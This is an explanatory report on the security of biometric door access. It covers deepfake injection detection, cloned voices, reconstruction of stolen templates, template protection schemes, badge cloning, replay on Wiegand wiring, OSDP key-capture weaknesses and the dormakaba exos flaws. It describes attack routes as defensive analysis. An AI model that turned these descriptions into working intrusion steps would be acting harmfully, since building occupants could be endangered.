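One defence is to check whether the video comes from a physical camera, instead of analysing the picture. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the identity verification company Verigram, built a detector that tries to change the camera's settings and measures the response. A physical camera usually takes time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one often changes faster, or reports a change it hasn't made. No single sign is reliable across all phones, browsers and cameras, so a machine-learning model combines several.

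They trained and tested the model on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The last column applies their results to 400 employees enrolling from home.

| Virtual cameras accepted (APCER) | Genuine sessions rejected (BPCER) | Genuine employees rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 58 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 273 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 367 |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the model effective and its false alarm rate low, but the lower two rows seem inconsistent with that. They recommend the loosest setting, with other checks to catch the attacks it misses. If a deepfake detector caught 80% of those, only 2% of all attacks would pass both checks. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a skilled attacker would try to defeat both. The company also reports noticeably better results with more training data but gives no figures.

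Rejecting 58 genuine employees would be intolerable at a door but may be acceptable during enrolment, because they can enrol at the front desk instead, which is also the safest way to do it.

Blocking known virtual cameras by name would achieve little. In about three-quarters of the attack sessions, the camera's label did not identify the software, often because someone had changed it to an innocent name such as "front". The detector also misses attacks that overwrite the video without using a virtual camera. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues leave those attacks to software restrictions and secure infrastructure. For example, an employer can require a dedicated app instead of a website, and have the phone's hardware confirm that nobody has modified the app or the operating system.

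Standards for injection are newer than those for fakes shown to a sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard behind most laboratory certificates for PAD, covers only presentation attacks, so even a perfect result doesn't show that a system can detect injection. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection detection. It treats the route into the system and the false content as separate parts of the attack, because a virtual camera can carry a simple photograph or an excellent deepfake. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is meant to build on it. NIST's 2025 rules for remote identity checks also call for controls that increase confidence that a picture comes from a real sensor. A buyer therefore needs separate evidence for presentation and injection attacks.

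### The US government's tests

Remote enrolment usually has to establish that the identity document is genuine, that the selfie matches it, and that the selfie shows a live person. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran its liveness tests as part of its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which covered all three tasks.

Matching gave the best results, followed by liveness detection and then document checking. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 matching systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals. Of seven document-checking products, one met the security target and another met the usability target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

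An impostor may therefore find it easier to fake the document than the face. If the document carries the impostor's own photograph beside Ruth's name, the selfie will show a live person who matches the photograph, so no deepfake is needed. Employers can prevent this by comparing the selfie with a photograph they took themselves, for instance at an in-person interview.

AI can also help forge identity documents. Korshunov (2025) describes the DeepID Challenge, the first public competition on detecting synthetic changes to them. It focused on injected images in which software had replaced the portrait or rewritten text such as a name or date. These changes are hard to spot because they affect only a small part of the image.

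RIVR's liveness results cover fakes shown to a camera, but not injection attacks. DHS has since widened the programme, as Kimery reported in September 2026 in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. The new round includes document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data, according to Newsroom America. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026) reports that DHS set out numerical benchmarks and details of the deepfake tests in October. Benchmarks are useful to developers, but a buyer needs the error rates of particular products.

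### Cloned voices

Speaker verification works much like face recognition. A neural network converts each recording into a vector and compares it with a stored one. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this method resists cloned voices.

Researchers trained three freely available voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, the limit NIST sets for logins.

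| Cloning program | Cloned speech accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| B | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| C | 82.7% | 0.679 |

Even the least successful program got in at over 4,000 times the 0.01% rate. Two recordings of the same real person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so the best clones were well inside the normal range. Raising the threshold far enough to exclude them would also exclude many genuine speakers.

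Hong and colleagues conclude that cloning can easily bypass commercial systems, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They tested a verifier of a well-known design that they had trained themselves on public recordings, rather than a vendor's product. They also don't report how often it rejected the real speakers. The experiment is still good evidence that a very low FMR offers little protection against clones.

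A separate detector of synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three programs it was trained on, meaning it could be set to accept 0.83% of fakes and reject 0.83% of real recordings. On speech from eight newer systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. That test was small. At that rate, the detector would accept about 42 of the 169 synthetic recordings and reject about 39 of the 157 real ones. Even allowing for chance in a sample this small, the error rate is too high for controlling access to a door.

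The change of language mattered much less. A detector trained on Mandarin had error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English collections. Background noise was more harmful, raising the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training on recordings with added noise lowered this to 2.55% and also slightly improved the result on clean speech.

Noise matters because a voice usually reaches a building through a roadside intercom or over a telephone line. The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) tested detectors on 21,000 recordings, including speech from 17 synthetic voice systems. The first task used unaltered speech, the second used speech that had been processed, for example by compression, and the third used speech deliberately altered to hide its synthetic origin. Results from the second and third tasks are the most relevant to a buyer, because an intercom always alters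 sound and an intruder has good reason to disguise a cloned voice.

Most doors don't use voice as a biometric, so the greater danger is that a cloned voice will fool a person. A guard may hear what sounds like Ruth on the intercom, saying she has forgotten her badge. A help desk may get a call from the same voice, asking to move her mobile badge to a new phone. In both cases, the voice may be judged only by a colleague who recognises it and wants to help, without a detector or a threshold.

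The defence is not to accept a voice as proof of identity. The help desk can hang up and call the number already on file, or require Ruth to appear in person before issuing a new credential. The guard can ask for a second proof that a voice cannot supply. These rules work equally well against perfect clones, so they won't need revising as voice generators improve. They depend on staff following them even when the caller is upset or senior, which is a problem for any override that relies on a person.

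### Synthetic data for defenders

Developers can use the same generative models to make training images for detectors. Real fingerprints are expensive to collect and subject to privacy rules, and someone has to make the fakes by hand. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (Abbas, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to generate images of live fingerprints and then alter them to look like fakes made from each of eight common materials.

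Researchers trained a fake-finger detector on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it on 1,000 real images, half of live fingers and half of fake ones.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 97% |
| Real and synthetic images | 100% |
| Synthetic images only | 52% |
| Synthetic images plus a quarter of the real ones | 81% |

Adding the synthetic images to real ones removed about 30 errors, but the synthetic images alone did hardly better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scanners, since the synthetic images imitated one model and the test images came from another. The known problem with unfamiliar sensors thus affects synthetic data too.

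The main weakness of the 100% result is that the test images, which came from a 2011 competition, showed the same kinds of fake as the real training images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that synthetic data helps with new kinds.

The synthetic fingerprints were also less varied than real ones. At the threshold recommended for the matching software, 57 of a million comparisons between different real fingers gave a false match. The two synthetic collections gave 92,181 and 14,457 false matches out of 1.1 million comparisons, or roughly 8% and 1%. Abbas and colleagues describe the synthetic prints as about as distinctive as real ones, but they reach this conclusion after raising the threshold separately for each collection. At the recommended threshold, the synthetic prints would give a badly misleading estimate of a door's FMR.

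The results are better on privacy. Abbas and colleagues compared the synthetic prints with the real ones used in training, at the same ordinary threshold. They found 118 matches in one collection and 155 in the other, each out of about 31 million comparisons. Prints from two different real people match more often than that, so the models do not seem to have copied the volunteers' fingerprints.

The most useful synthetic voices for training would come from the newest generators, which raised the detector's error rate thirtyfold. Hong and colleagues recommend updating the training data continually, but note that new generators appear every month while retraining can take months or years. They also recommend developing detectors that learn features that synthetic speech shares, and using a second authentication factor in the meantime.

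## Stolen and reconstructed biometric templates

To copy Ruth's finger or face, an intruder needs a sample or record of it to start from. The building's access system keeps such a record, normally a template rather than a picture. Templates can be turned back into usable images, although biometrics researchers once thought this was impossible, as Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024) recall in their survey *Reversing the Irreversible*. It therefore matters where Ruth's template is stored and how well the system protects it.

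### Where templates are stored

| Place | What a thief gets |
|---|---|
| Ruth's card | Ruth's template |
| Reader | Templates of everyone who uses that door |
| Controller | Templates of everyone who uses any of its doors |
| Central server | Everyone's templates, usually with names and permissions |

The reader is a poor place to store templates because it is mounted on the unprotected side of the wall. Storing each person's template on their own card limits the damage from a theft to one person, but the reader must verify that the employer put the template there. Otherwise an impostor could carry a card with Ruth's number and the impostor's own fingerprint. A digital signature covering both the number and the template prevents this.

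A thief who can also change the records on the server can put another template under Ruth's name instead of copying her biometrics.

### Why a template can't be hashed like a password

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and checks that the result is identical to the stored hash.

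*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) explains why password-style hashing fails for biometrics. Unlike a password, which must match exactly, a biometric sample only has to be close to an earlier sample from the same person. But even a tiny change in the input produces a completely different hash. If a single ridge point on Ruth's finger moves by one unit, the new hash is no closer to the stored one than a stranger's would be.

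Ordinary encryption avoids this problem, but the system has to decrypt the template to compare it, so it needs access to the key. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that encryption therefore gives no security if a thief takes everything the system stores. It still helps against someone who gets only the database or a backup.

### Rebuilding fingers and faces

In 2001, Hill raised the possibility of rebuilding a fingerprint from its template, and later work greatly improved the results. *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (Wijewardena, Grosz and colleagues, 2022) compares its method with earlier ones by Feng and Jain and by Cao and Jain, and also cites an early result for faces by Mai and colleagues. The newest face results come from *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

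The table shows how often a rebuilt image matched the picture that produced the stolen template ("same sample") or a different picture of the same finger or face ("another sample").

| Rebuilt from | False match rate | Same sample | Another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint minutiae, Feng and Jain | 0.1% | 94% | 46% |
| Fingerprint minutiae, Cao and Jain | 0.01% | 100% | 85% |
| Fingerprint minutiae, Wijewardena and colleagues | 0.01% | 100% | 98% |
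| Face vector, Mai and colleagues | 0.1% | 95% | 58% |
| Face vector from a known model, Shen and colleagues | 0.1% | 99% | 57% |
| Face vectors from six unfamiliar models, Shen and colleagues | 0.1% | 25–37% | 15–17% |

The studies used different collections of pictures, so small differences between rows mean little. The "same sample" column applies to the door whose template was stolen, since that door still compares visitors with that template. The last column is closer to what happens if Ruth enrols again, or if the thief tries another building where she is on file.

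Reconstructing a face from a stolen vector is much easier if the thief knows which neural network produced it. Shen and colleagues tested four earlier reconstruction methods, which succeeded about 99% of the time on the network they were trained on but about 0.1% of the time on unfamiliar networks. The lower figure is what chance gives at that false match rate. Shen and colleagues' own method, trained on five kinds of vector, succeeded on unfamiliar networks about a third of the time. Keeping the network secret therefore gives some protection, but less than it used to, and a thief can often find out which product a building uses.

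Fingerprint templates made by a neural network behave similarly. When Wijewardena and colleagues rebuilt fingerprints from them, 86% matched the same sample on the same network, but fewer than 1% did on a commercial matcher.

A face rebuilt from one recognition system's vectors can fool another system. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, rebuilt faces from the vectors of six systems and tested them on four others. Average success ranged from 68% to 84%, depending on which system the vectors came from. However, the false match rate was 1%, which is 100 times NIST's limit for logins. Stricter settings probably make the attack less successful. In earlier work listed in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), face inversion succeeded 94% to 98% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%, while the one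 method tested at 0.01% succeeded 73% of the time.

### Rebuilding irises

Gomez-Barrero and Galbally list one iris method that succeeded more than 96% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%, and another that reached 94% at 0.01%. An iris door can use a far stricter threshold. Daugman puts the odds of a false match at a distance of 0.32 at one in 26 million, so a rebuilt iris that passes at one in 10,000 may well fail there. *Resist* (2020) rebuilt irises from three kinds of template and found that templates made by neural networks were harder to invert than those made with wave-shaped filters like Daugman's.

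### From a rebuilt image to an open door

All these experiments compared digital images in software. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) describes two ways a thief could use a rebuilt face against a real system, either by showing the camera a fake made from it or by injecting the image behind the camera.

Gomez-Barrero and Galbally cite a 2003 analysis by Bromba, who concluded that people could misuse templates even if it was impossible to reconstruct an image from them. For instance, someone with two stolen databases could compare their templates to find the people who appear in both.

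### Two large leaks, and newer ones

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held records of background investigations into federal employees and applicants. That September it estimated that intruders had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million (OPM, 2015). This was about a quarter of the 21.5 million people affected by the breach. According to *Millions more government fingerprints deemed stolen* (Dilanian, 2015), the thieves took fingerprint images, so they did not need to reconstruct the prints from templates. US officials believed the breach was a Chinese espionage operation.

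BioStar 2, made by Suprema, is closer to Ruth's case because it is software for running doors. In August 2019, two researchers working with the review site vpnMentor found that they could read its databases over the internet. Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* reports that 27.8 million records (23 gigabytes) were exposed, including more than a million fingerprint records. The researchers found the leak on 5 August and reported it two days later, and it was closed on 13 August, according to E-Commerce Times' *28M Records Exposed in Biometric Security Data Breach*.

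The database also held unencrypted usernames and passwords, and the researchers reached the administrators' controls, which may have been more dangerous than the exposure of the fingerprints. An intruder with the same access could have registered their own face and fingerprints under a new user, or substituted them for an existing user's. SecurityInfoWatch's *Biometric data exposed in Suprema BioStar 2 breach* reports the researchers' warning that criminals could use the accounts and permissions to enter buildings. The exposure doesn't prove that anyone else copied the data.

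Several leaks in 2026 were larger or added other kinds of data:

- Intruders had access to data from NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital system, from November 2025 to February 2026. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) reports that the confirmed breach affected at least 1.8 million people and included biometric data. The group's figure of 12 million is unconfirmed.
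- In August a researcher found an exposed database with more than nine million user images at ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*.
- In September the company IDScan confirmed a breach after someone offered 170 million identity documents for sale, as McConvey (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*.

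Identity documents usually carry a photograph beside a name, which can help someone fake that person's face even though the documents aren't templates. Template protection doesn't cover stored photographs, so employers should delete enrolment images they no longer need.

### Is a stolen biometric lost for life?

After the BioStar 2 leak and a separate theft of travellers' photographs, US Senator Mark Warner wrote that facial images "cannot be replaced like a password or a license plate number" (Office of Sen. Warner (2019)). *DiffMI* (2025) makes the same argument about face vectors. If Ruth's employer deletes her template and re-enrols her with the same software, the new vector will be close to the old one, so the stolen copy will still be useful.

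The usual reply is that a biometric was never a secret. Ruth shows her face to everyone she meets, so a door is badly designed if it's secure only while nobody has a picture of her. Security should depend on whether a living person with that face is standing at the reader, and a stolen template can't supply one.

The reply is convincing for a sealed reader that detects fakes well, particularly if a guard is watching or the door also requires a badge. It is also stronger for faces than for irises or retinas, because an intruder could photograph a face in the street and would gain little more from a leak.

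It is much weaker at an unattended door with poor PAD. In LivDet2025, the fingerprint system with the best balance of errors still accepted about one fake in six. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could defeat face authentication on a large share of smartphones on sale. Liveness detection also can't stop someone who injects data behind the sensor.

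Stolen fingerprint data can also become easier to misuse over time. In 2015 OPM said that the ability to misuse fingerprint data was limited but could change as technology evolved. Ruth's fingerprints will last for decades, and detectors will have to catch new kinds of fakes for as long as she uses her fingerprints for access.

Stolen biometric data can cause harm even if no one makes a fake. Dilanian reports that the stolen OPM data could help China identify American spies abroad. If an undercover officer scans their own finger at a foreign border, a match with the stolen records could expose them.

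A system can use replaceable templates even though a person can't replace a finger. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 requires templates that nobody can turn back into the original sample, and designers can try to meet this requirement in several ways.

### Cancelable transforms

A cancelable transform changes the template according to a rule chosen for each person, and the system compares only transformed samples. After a leak, the employer picks a new rule.

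Ruth's face template in the earlier example was (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose her rule is to move the last number to the front and then reverse the sign of the second. The system stores (0, −0.8, 0.6). This morning's vector, (0.6, 0.8, 0), becomes (0, −0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to the stored template is still 0.96.

After a theft, her new rule might swap the first two numbers and reverse the sign of the first, which gives (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The stolen template's similarity to the new one is −0.64, so the stolen copy no longer works.

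This toy rule doesn't reduce accuracy and takes almost no time, but anyone who learns it can undo it. One precaution is to keep the rule on Ruth's badge and the transformed template on the server. Real schemes also use transforms that are harder to reverse. Han and colleagues describe PolyProtect, which combines the numbers in polynomials, and MLP-Hash, which passes them through a random network and rounds the results to bits. Rounding discards detail, which makes reversal harder but can also make Ruth harder to recognise. The protection is still incomplete, as Han and colleagues report that their method can rebuild faces from protected vectors too.

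### Fuzzy commitment

Fuzzy commitment avoids the hashing problem by hashing a random key instead of the template. The template hides the key, and an error-correcting code compensates for small differences between samples.

Suppose the key is 101. Repeating each bit three times gives the codeword 111 000 111. The first nine bits of Ruth's iris template in the earlier example are 101 100 101. The system writes 0 where the two strings agree and 1 where they differ, which gives the offset 010 100 010. It stores the offset and a hash of the key, then deletes the template and the key.

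At the door, the system combines the new sample with the offset in the same way and takes a majority vote in each group of three:

| Person | New sample | Combined with the offset | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth this morning | 101 000 101 | 111 100 111 | 101 |
| A stranger | 001 010 001 | 011 110 011 | 111 |

Ruth's sample differs from her template in one bit, and the vote corrects it. Her key has the right hash and the stranger's doesn't.

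A thief could try all eight possible keys, so a real key must be much longer. The offset also narrows down the template, because only eight of the 512 possible nine-bit templates are consistent with it. Longer repeats would correct more errors but leave room for fewer key bits. Even an iris code has little room for both, because its 2,048 bits vary only as much as about 249 coin tosses.

Face vectors contain fractions rather than bits, so similar schemes use a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in place of codewords. Prabhakar and colleagues showed that the stored offset leaks enough for an attacker to rebuild faces. They then designed Snapper-FE, which stores no offset. It rounds the vector to lattice points in 21 blocks, hashes each block separately and accepts a person if at least four hashes match. These are their results on a standard collection of face photographs:

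| Protection | Genuine users rejected | Strangers accepted | Rebuilt faces that matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Facial-FE, E8 lattice | 4.5% | 11.9% | 99.7% |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice | 5.2% | 4.5% | 65.1% |
| Snapper-FE | 10.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Inversion did no better than guessing against Snapper-FE. Each check takes only about 0.9 milliseconds, but the protection reduces accuracy. More than one in 20 strangers claiming to be Ruth would get in. Taking several pictures and going by the majority lowers the share of strangers admitted to below 2% and accepts over 92% of genuine users, which Prabhakar and colleagues consider comparable to the unprotected system. But NIST's limit for logins is 0.01%, and even the unprotected system in this test was far from meeting it. The security proof also assumes that each block is hard to guess, and Prabhakar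 and colleagues leave measuring how hard it is on real faces to future work.

### Comparing encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The reader encrypts Ruth's new sample, the server works out its distance from her encrypted template, and a separate machine with the key decrypts only the distance. A thief who copies the server's files gets nothing readable. The key must stay on the separate machine because it can also decrypt the templates.

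Comparing templates in encrypted form hardly affects accuracy, but the speed varies widely. *CipherFace* (2025) reports no loss of accuracy and an extra 38 milliseconds for a face vector of 128 numbers, in a process that took 1.6 seconds in total. In *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026), one encrypted iris comparison took almost five minutes, against 0.003 seconds without encryption. The distance between a genuine pair was 0.1627 with or without encryption, and the distance between two different people was 0.4701 with encryption and 0.4703 without. The iris codes had more than 10,000 usable bits, which probably explains part of the difference in speed between the two systems.

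A face reader could therefore use encrypted comparison to check one claimed identity. Comparing a scan with the templates of all 400 people at Ruth's workplace, one after another, would take about 12 seconds with the face system and 33 hours with the iris system.

### Matching on the card

The simplest way to avoid the theft of a central template database is to store each person's template only on their own card. With on-card matching, Ruth's template stays in the chip on her badge. The reader scans her finger and sends the new sample to the chip, which compares it with the template and returns only the result. The card must also prove that it is genuine, as a PIV card does, because a counterfeit could be built to approve everybody.

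The card's chip has far less computing power and memory than a server, so aligning two sets of minutiae takes longer, and a simpler matcher may make more errors. Faces are easier to match on a card because the reader can run the neural network, and the card only has to compare two vectors. A compromised reader could still record each new sample.

Storing templates on badges works only for verification, so nobody can enter without a badge. If Ruth loses hers, she has to enrol again unless her employer kept a copy of her template. Keeping copies would recreate the database that the badges were meant to replace.

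## Badges, wiring and door controllers

An intruder often doesn't need Ruth's finger or a copy of it. Even when a reader checks a fingerprint first, the controller unlocks the door based on a number, so anyone who can send it that number another way can open the door, however good the sensor is.

Jones and colleagues review a fingerprint reader from HID, the market leader in door readers. It compares the user's finger with a template stored on their badge. The standard version then sends the badge number to the controller unencrypted, and encryption requires a plug-in module.

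### Badges that anyone can copy

Low-frequency (125 kHz) badges date from the 1980s. Such a badge transmits its number repeatedly while it is near a reader. It has no secret key and doesn't encrypt the number, so a device that can receive the number can also reproduce it. The error-checking bits don't prevent this, because a forger can calculate them too. An intruder who briefly borrows Ruth's badge, or learns its number and format, can make a working copy.

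This weakness has long been public. In 2007 the security firm IOActive withdrew a conference talk on copying HID's badges after HID objected, but hobbyists later published the details. Reitan, who works for HID, acknowledges that these badges offer minimal protection against copying and recommends them only for small businesses and buildings with basic needs.

Newer cards operate at 13.56 MHz and contain a chip that can do cryptography. Jones and colleagues trace how well each generation has lasted:

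| Card | Introduced | Protection | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGIC Prime | 1992 | Secret checksums, but no secret key | By 2011 they could read, write and imitate it |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | A secret cipher | They worked out the cipher by 2008 and could extract the keys |
| iClass | 2002 | A key for each card, calculated from one master key | They extracted the master key from a reader in 2010 |
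| DESFire, first version | 2002 | A published cipher, Triple DES | By 2011 they could recover the key by measuring the card's power use |
| DESFire EV1, EV2 and EV3 | 2008–2020 | A stronger published cipher, AES | No published attack by January 2024 |
| Seos | 2018 | Cryptography in an unpublished protocol | No published attack by January 2024 |

The makers of LEGIC Prime and MIFARE Classic relied partly on keeping their designs secret, which failed once researchers examined the chips. The failure was widespread because by 2008 MIFARE Classic was the world's most widely used contactless smart card. The attack on the first DESFire card was much harder, requiring special equipment, many precise measurements and considerable skill, so a casual thief could never realistically have used it.

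### What a current card does

Current cards use mutual authentication, in which the card and the reader each prove that they know a secret key without transmitting it. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The card sends the reader a serial number.
2. The reader combines the serial number with a master key to calculate that card's own key.
3. The reader sends a random number. The card encrypts it with its key, and the reader checks the result.
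4. The card sends a random number of its own and checks the reader's result in the same way.
5. The card releases its identifier in encrypted form.

A toy example shows why replaying a recording of this exchange doesn't work. Suppose the key on Ruth's card is 7, and "encrypting" means multiplying by the key and keeping the last two digits. On Tuesday the reader sends 12 and the card returns 84. On Wednesday the reader sends 31, and the right answer is 17 (from 217), so an intruder who replays 84 fails. An eavesdropper could easily work out this key from 12 and 84, but working out the key is impractical with a cipher such as AES.

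If each card has its own key, a thief who extracts one card's key can copy only that card. iClass cards had their own keys but were still vulnerable, because every standard reader contained the same master key and readers are mounted on the unprotected side of the wall. HID then offered customers their own master keys, which limits the damage from a leak to one customer, although researchers found attacks on that version as well. In 2012, HID added another layer of protection with a new version, iClass SE.

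Public-key cryptography removes the shared secret. In the Public Key Open Credential (PKOC), an open standard, the card or phone holds a private key that never leaves it. The reader needs only the matching public key, so an intruder who takes it apart finds nothing that would help to copy a card. The Security Industry Association's *The State of Industry Standards in 2026* (2026) reports that PKOC products are already in use and that an organisation can switch to them over several years while its old cards still work. The PIV cards of US federal employees use the same principle.

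The clean record of the newest DESFire cards and Seos is encouraging, but Jones and colleagues checked it in January 2024. Seos's record is also weaker evidence because HID doesn't publish the protocol, so outsiders have had less to examine. Phone badges are even harder to judge. Five of the manufacturers that Jones and colleagues reviewed offer them, and all five say they use encryption, but none publishes how its system works.

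A secure card also doesn't help much if the reader still accepts easily copied ones. HID's current readers can handle every type of HID card from the past 30 years, so it's easy to replace badges gradually. But until the administrator turns off the old types, an intruder can use a copied low-frequency badge at a door where most people carry a modern card.

### The cable to the controller

Even the best card exchange ends at the reader, which then has to pass the identifier on. Most systems use a Wiegand link, a type of connection used in readers since the 1980s. The reader sends each bit as a brief pulse on one of two data wires, one for zeros and the other for ones. At the usual rate of one bit per millisecond, Ruth's 26-bit number takes about a fortieth of a second to send.

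Wiegand has no encryption, and Ruth's badge produces the same pulses every time, so a recording works as well as the badge. In 2015 researchers demonstrated a cheap device that could sit behind a reader, record the numbers passing through and replay them later. The keypad uses the same cable, so the device could also record Ruth's PIN. If she also had to scan her finger, the controller would receive the result of that check as the same badge number, so an intruder at this point on the cable could get past all three factors with one recording.

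Wiegand also sends data only from the reader to the controller, so the controller can't check whether the reader is still connected. If somebody disconnects it, the controller receives nothing, just as when nobody is at the door. Most readers have a tamper switch or sensor that detects removal from the wall, but it helps only if the installer connected it and somebody responds to the alarm.

Reitan writes that most existing systems use Wiegand wiring and warns that an unencrypted link can take away much of a secure card's value. If an employer gives all its staff new cards but keeps the old wiring, people can no longer copy the badges but can still record the badge data as it passes over the wiring.

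### OSDP and its optional encryption

The intended replacement is the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), which three manufacturers created in 2008 and which became an international standard in 2020. Messages go both ways, and the controller contacts each reader constantly, so it detects when one stops responding.

OSDP can also encrypt the link with a feature called Secure Channel. The reader and the controller hold the same base key and derive a new session key from it for each connection, so an attacker can't replay messages recorded in an earlier session. Each message includes a short code calculated from its contents and the session key, which lets the receiver detect and reject altered messages.

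In 2023 Dan Petro and David Vargas of the security firm Bishop Fox showed how an intruder with access to the cable could get around this protection. Bishop Fox's *Badge of Shame* describes five main weaknesses:

| Weakness | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption is optional | A product can support OSDP and encrypt nothing | Confirm that both the reader and the controller encrypt |
| The reader lists its capabilities in an unencrypted message | If someone alters the message, some controllers carry on without encryption | Set the controller to refuse unencrypted readers |
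| Many controllers stay in installation mode | The controller gives the base key to any device that requests it | Turn the mode off after installation |
| Some products use simple keys copied from sample code | An intruder can guess the key | Use random keys |
| The controller sends each new reader its base key over the cable | A hidden recorder can capture the key | Set the key over a short cable beside the controller, and investigate every tamper alarm and reader failure |

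None of these attacks breaks the encryption. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but Bishop Fox needed only 768 guesses to cover the simplest patterns. The researchers did not measure how many installed systems have each weakness. They say "many" controllers stay in installation mode, and one controller they bought that was advertised as supporting OSDP had no encryption.

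The Security Industry Association, which maintains the standard, replied for the industry in *Black Hat 2023 Session Underscores Importance of Implementing OSDP Properly* (2023). It thanked the researchers but attributed the findings to how manufacturers build products and how installers set them up. It promised revisions in version 2.3 and recommended its testing programme, OSDP Verified, which Bishop Fox had also recommended.

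This reply is fair for the third and fourth weaknesses, which a careful manufacturer or installer can avoid. It is less convincing for the first, because the standard allows a product to leave out encryption, and it doesn't address the fifth. Vargas told IT Brew that the "fatal flaw" of OSDP is the lack of a secure way to get the key to the reader. Still, both researchers call OSDP a clear upgrade from Wiegand and see no reason to delay adopting it. When OSDP is configured well, an intruder mostly has to capture the key during set-up, which involves tampering with a reader and risking discovery.

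Three years later, *Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP)*, the Security Industry Association's official page for the standard, lists 2.2.2, from October 2024, as the latest version. In March 2026 the committee's leaders presented Secure Channel 2, which uses 256-bit keys, and said the priority was now consistent implementation rather than wider adoption. Longer keys alone would not have stopped any of the five attacks, so a buyer should ask how a product with Secure Channel 2 delivers the first key and whether it can still fall back to an unencrypted link.

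Testing has made more progress. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), 222 products from 32 companies and brands had passed OSDP Verified by July. A device that passes can follow the standard, but the installer still has to turn on encryption.

The association also confirmed in March that any manufacturer may use OSDP's Transparent Mode, which passes application data between devices over the encrypted link (Security Industry Association, 2026). This mode lets the card communicate directly with the controller, while the reader does little more than relay their messages. The card keys can then stay inside the protected area, so a thief who takes a reader off the wall doesn't get them.

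### Twenty-two flaws in one product line

Controllers and servers are computers, and an intruder who can send them commands doesn't need a card number. The most detailed public study of such a system is *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, published in January 2026 by Stockenreitner and Schober of the security firm SEC Consult. It describes 20 catalogued flaws and two uncatalogued ones in the Swiss manufacturer dormakaba's exos 9300 management software, its Access Manager controllers and a reader with a keypad.

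Independent researchers rarely get to test such systems, because they are expensive and manufacturers don't sell them to the public. SEC Consult happened to have one because it had chosen exos for its new office in 2017. When it moved out in 2023, it took the system apart and rebuilt it as a test bench.

The flaws fall into five classes:

| Class | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak authentication | 7 | The controller obeys an order to release a door without checking who sent it |
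| Unprotected data and hardware | 5 | Older controllers store PINs as readable text |
| Built-in or predictable passwords and keys | 4 | The server software contains accounts with fixed passwords |
| Weak default passwords | 3 | Older controllers never require anyone to change the factory password |
| Excessive privileges and programming errors | 3 | The controller's web server runs with full control of the device |

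The missing authentication was the most serious problem, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. When a guard clicks "release door" in exos, the server sends the controller a short unencrypted message. Stockenreitner and Schober found that the controller obeyed the same message from any other computer on the network. The sender needed only the controller's identifier, which follows a predictable pattern.

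A similar service on the server gave out cardholders' PINs and accepted invented log entries with any date. An intruder could use it to make the log show that Ruth entered the laboratory at 7.40 on a day when she was at home. Investigators usually rely on the log to find out what happened, so a false entry may be as damaging as an open door.

The built-in passwords belonged to five "legacy" accounts that the software still used, and with them an intruder could open any door through the server. An even older service on the server came from a product that let people open doors with their mobile phones some 20 years ago. Few customers had a licence for it, but it still accepted commands without authentication. The controller's web server came from a demonstration program that its author had never meant for real use.

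The default passwords show that the manufacturer was not solely at fault. Over several years, SEC Consult's staff had seen many dormakaba systems during security assessments for clients. Certified companies had installed them, and every one still had the factory password.

### Disclosure and repair

SEC Consult contacted dormakaba in April 2024 and published its findings 21 months later. According to heise's *Access control systems*, dormakaba said it had fixed the flaws gradually through its normal software releases, which included field tests with selected customers. Stockenreitner and Schober praise the company's cooperation. The delay gave customers time to update, but it also left most of them unaware of how exposed they were.

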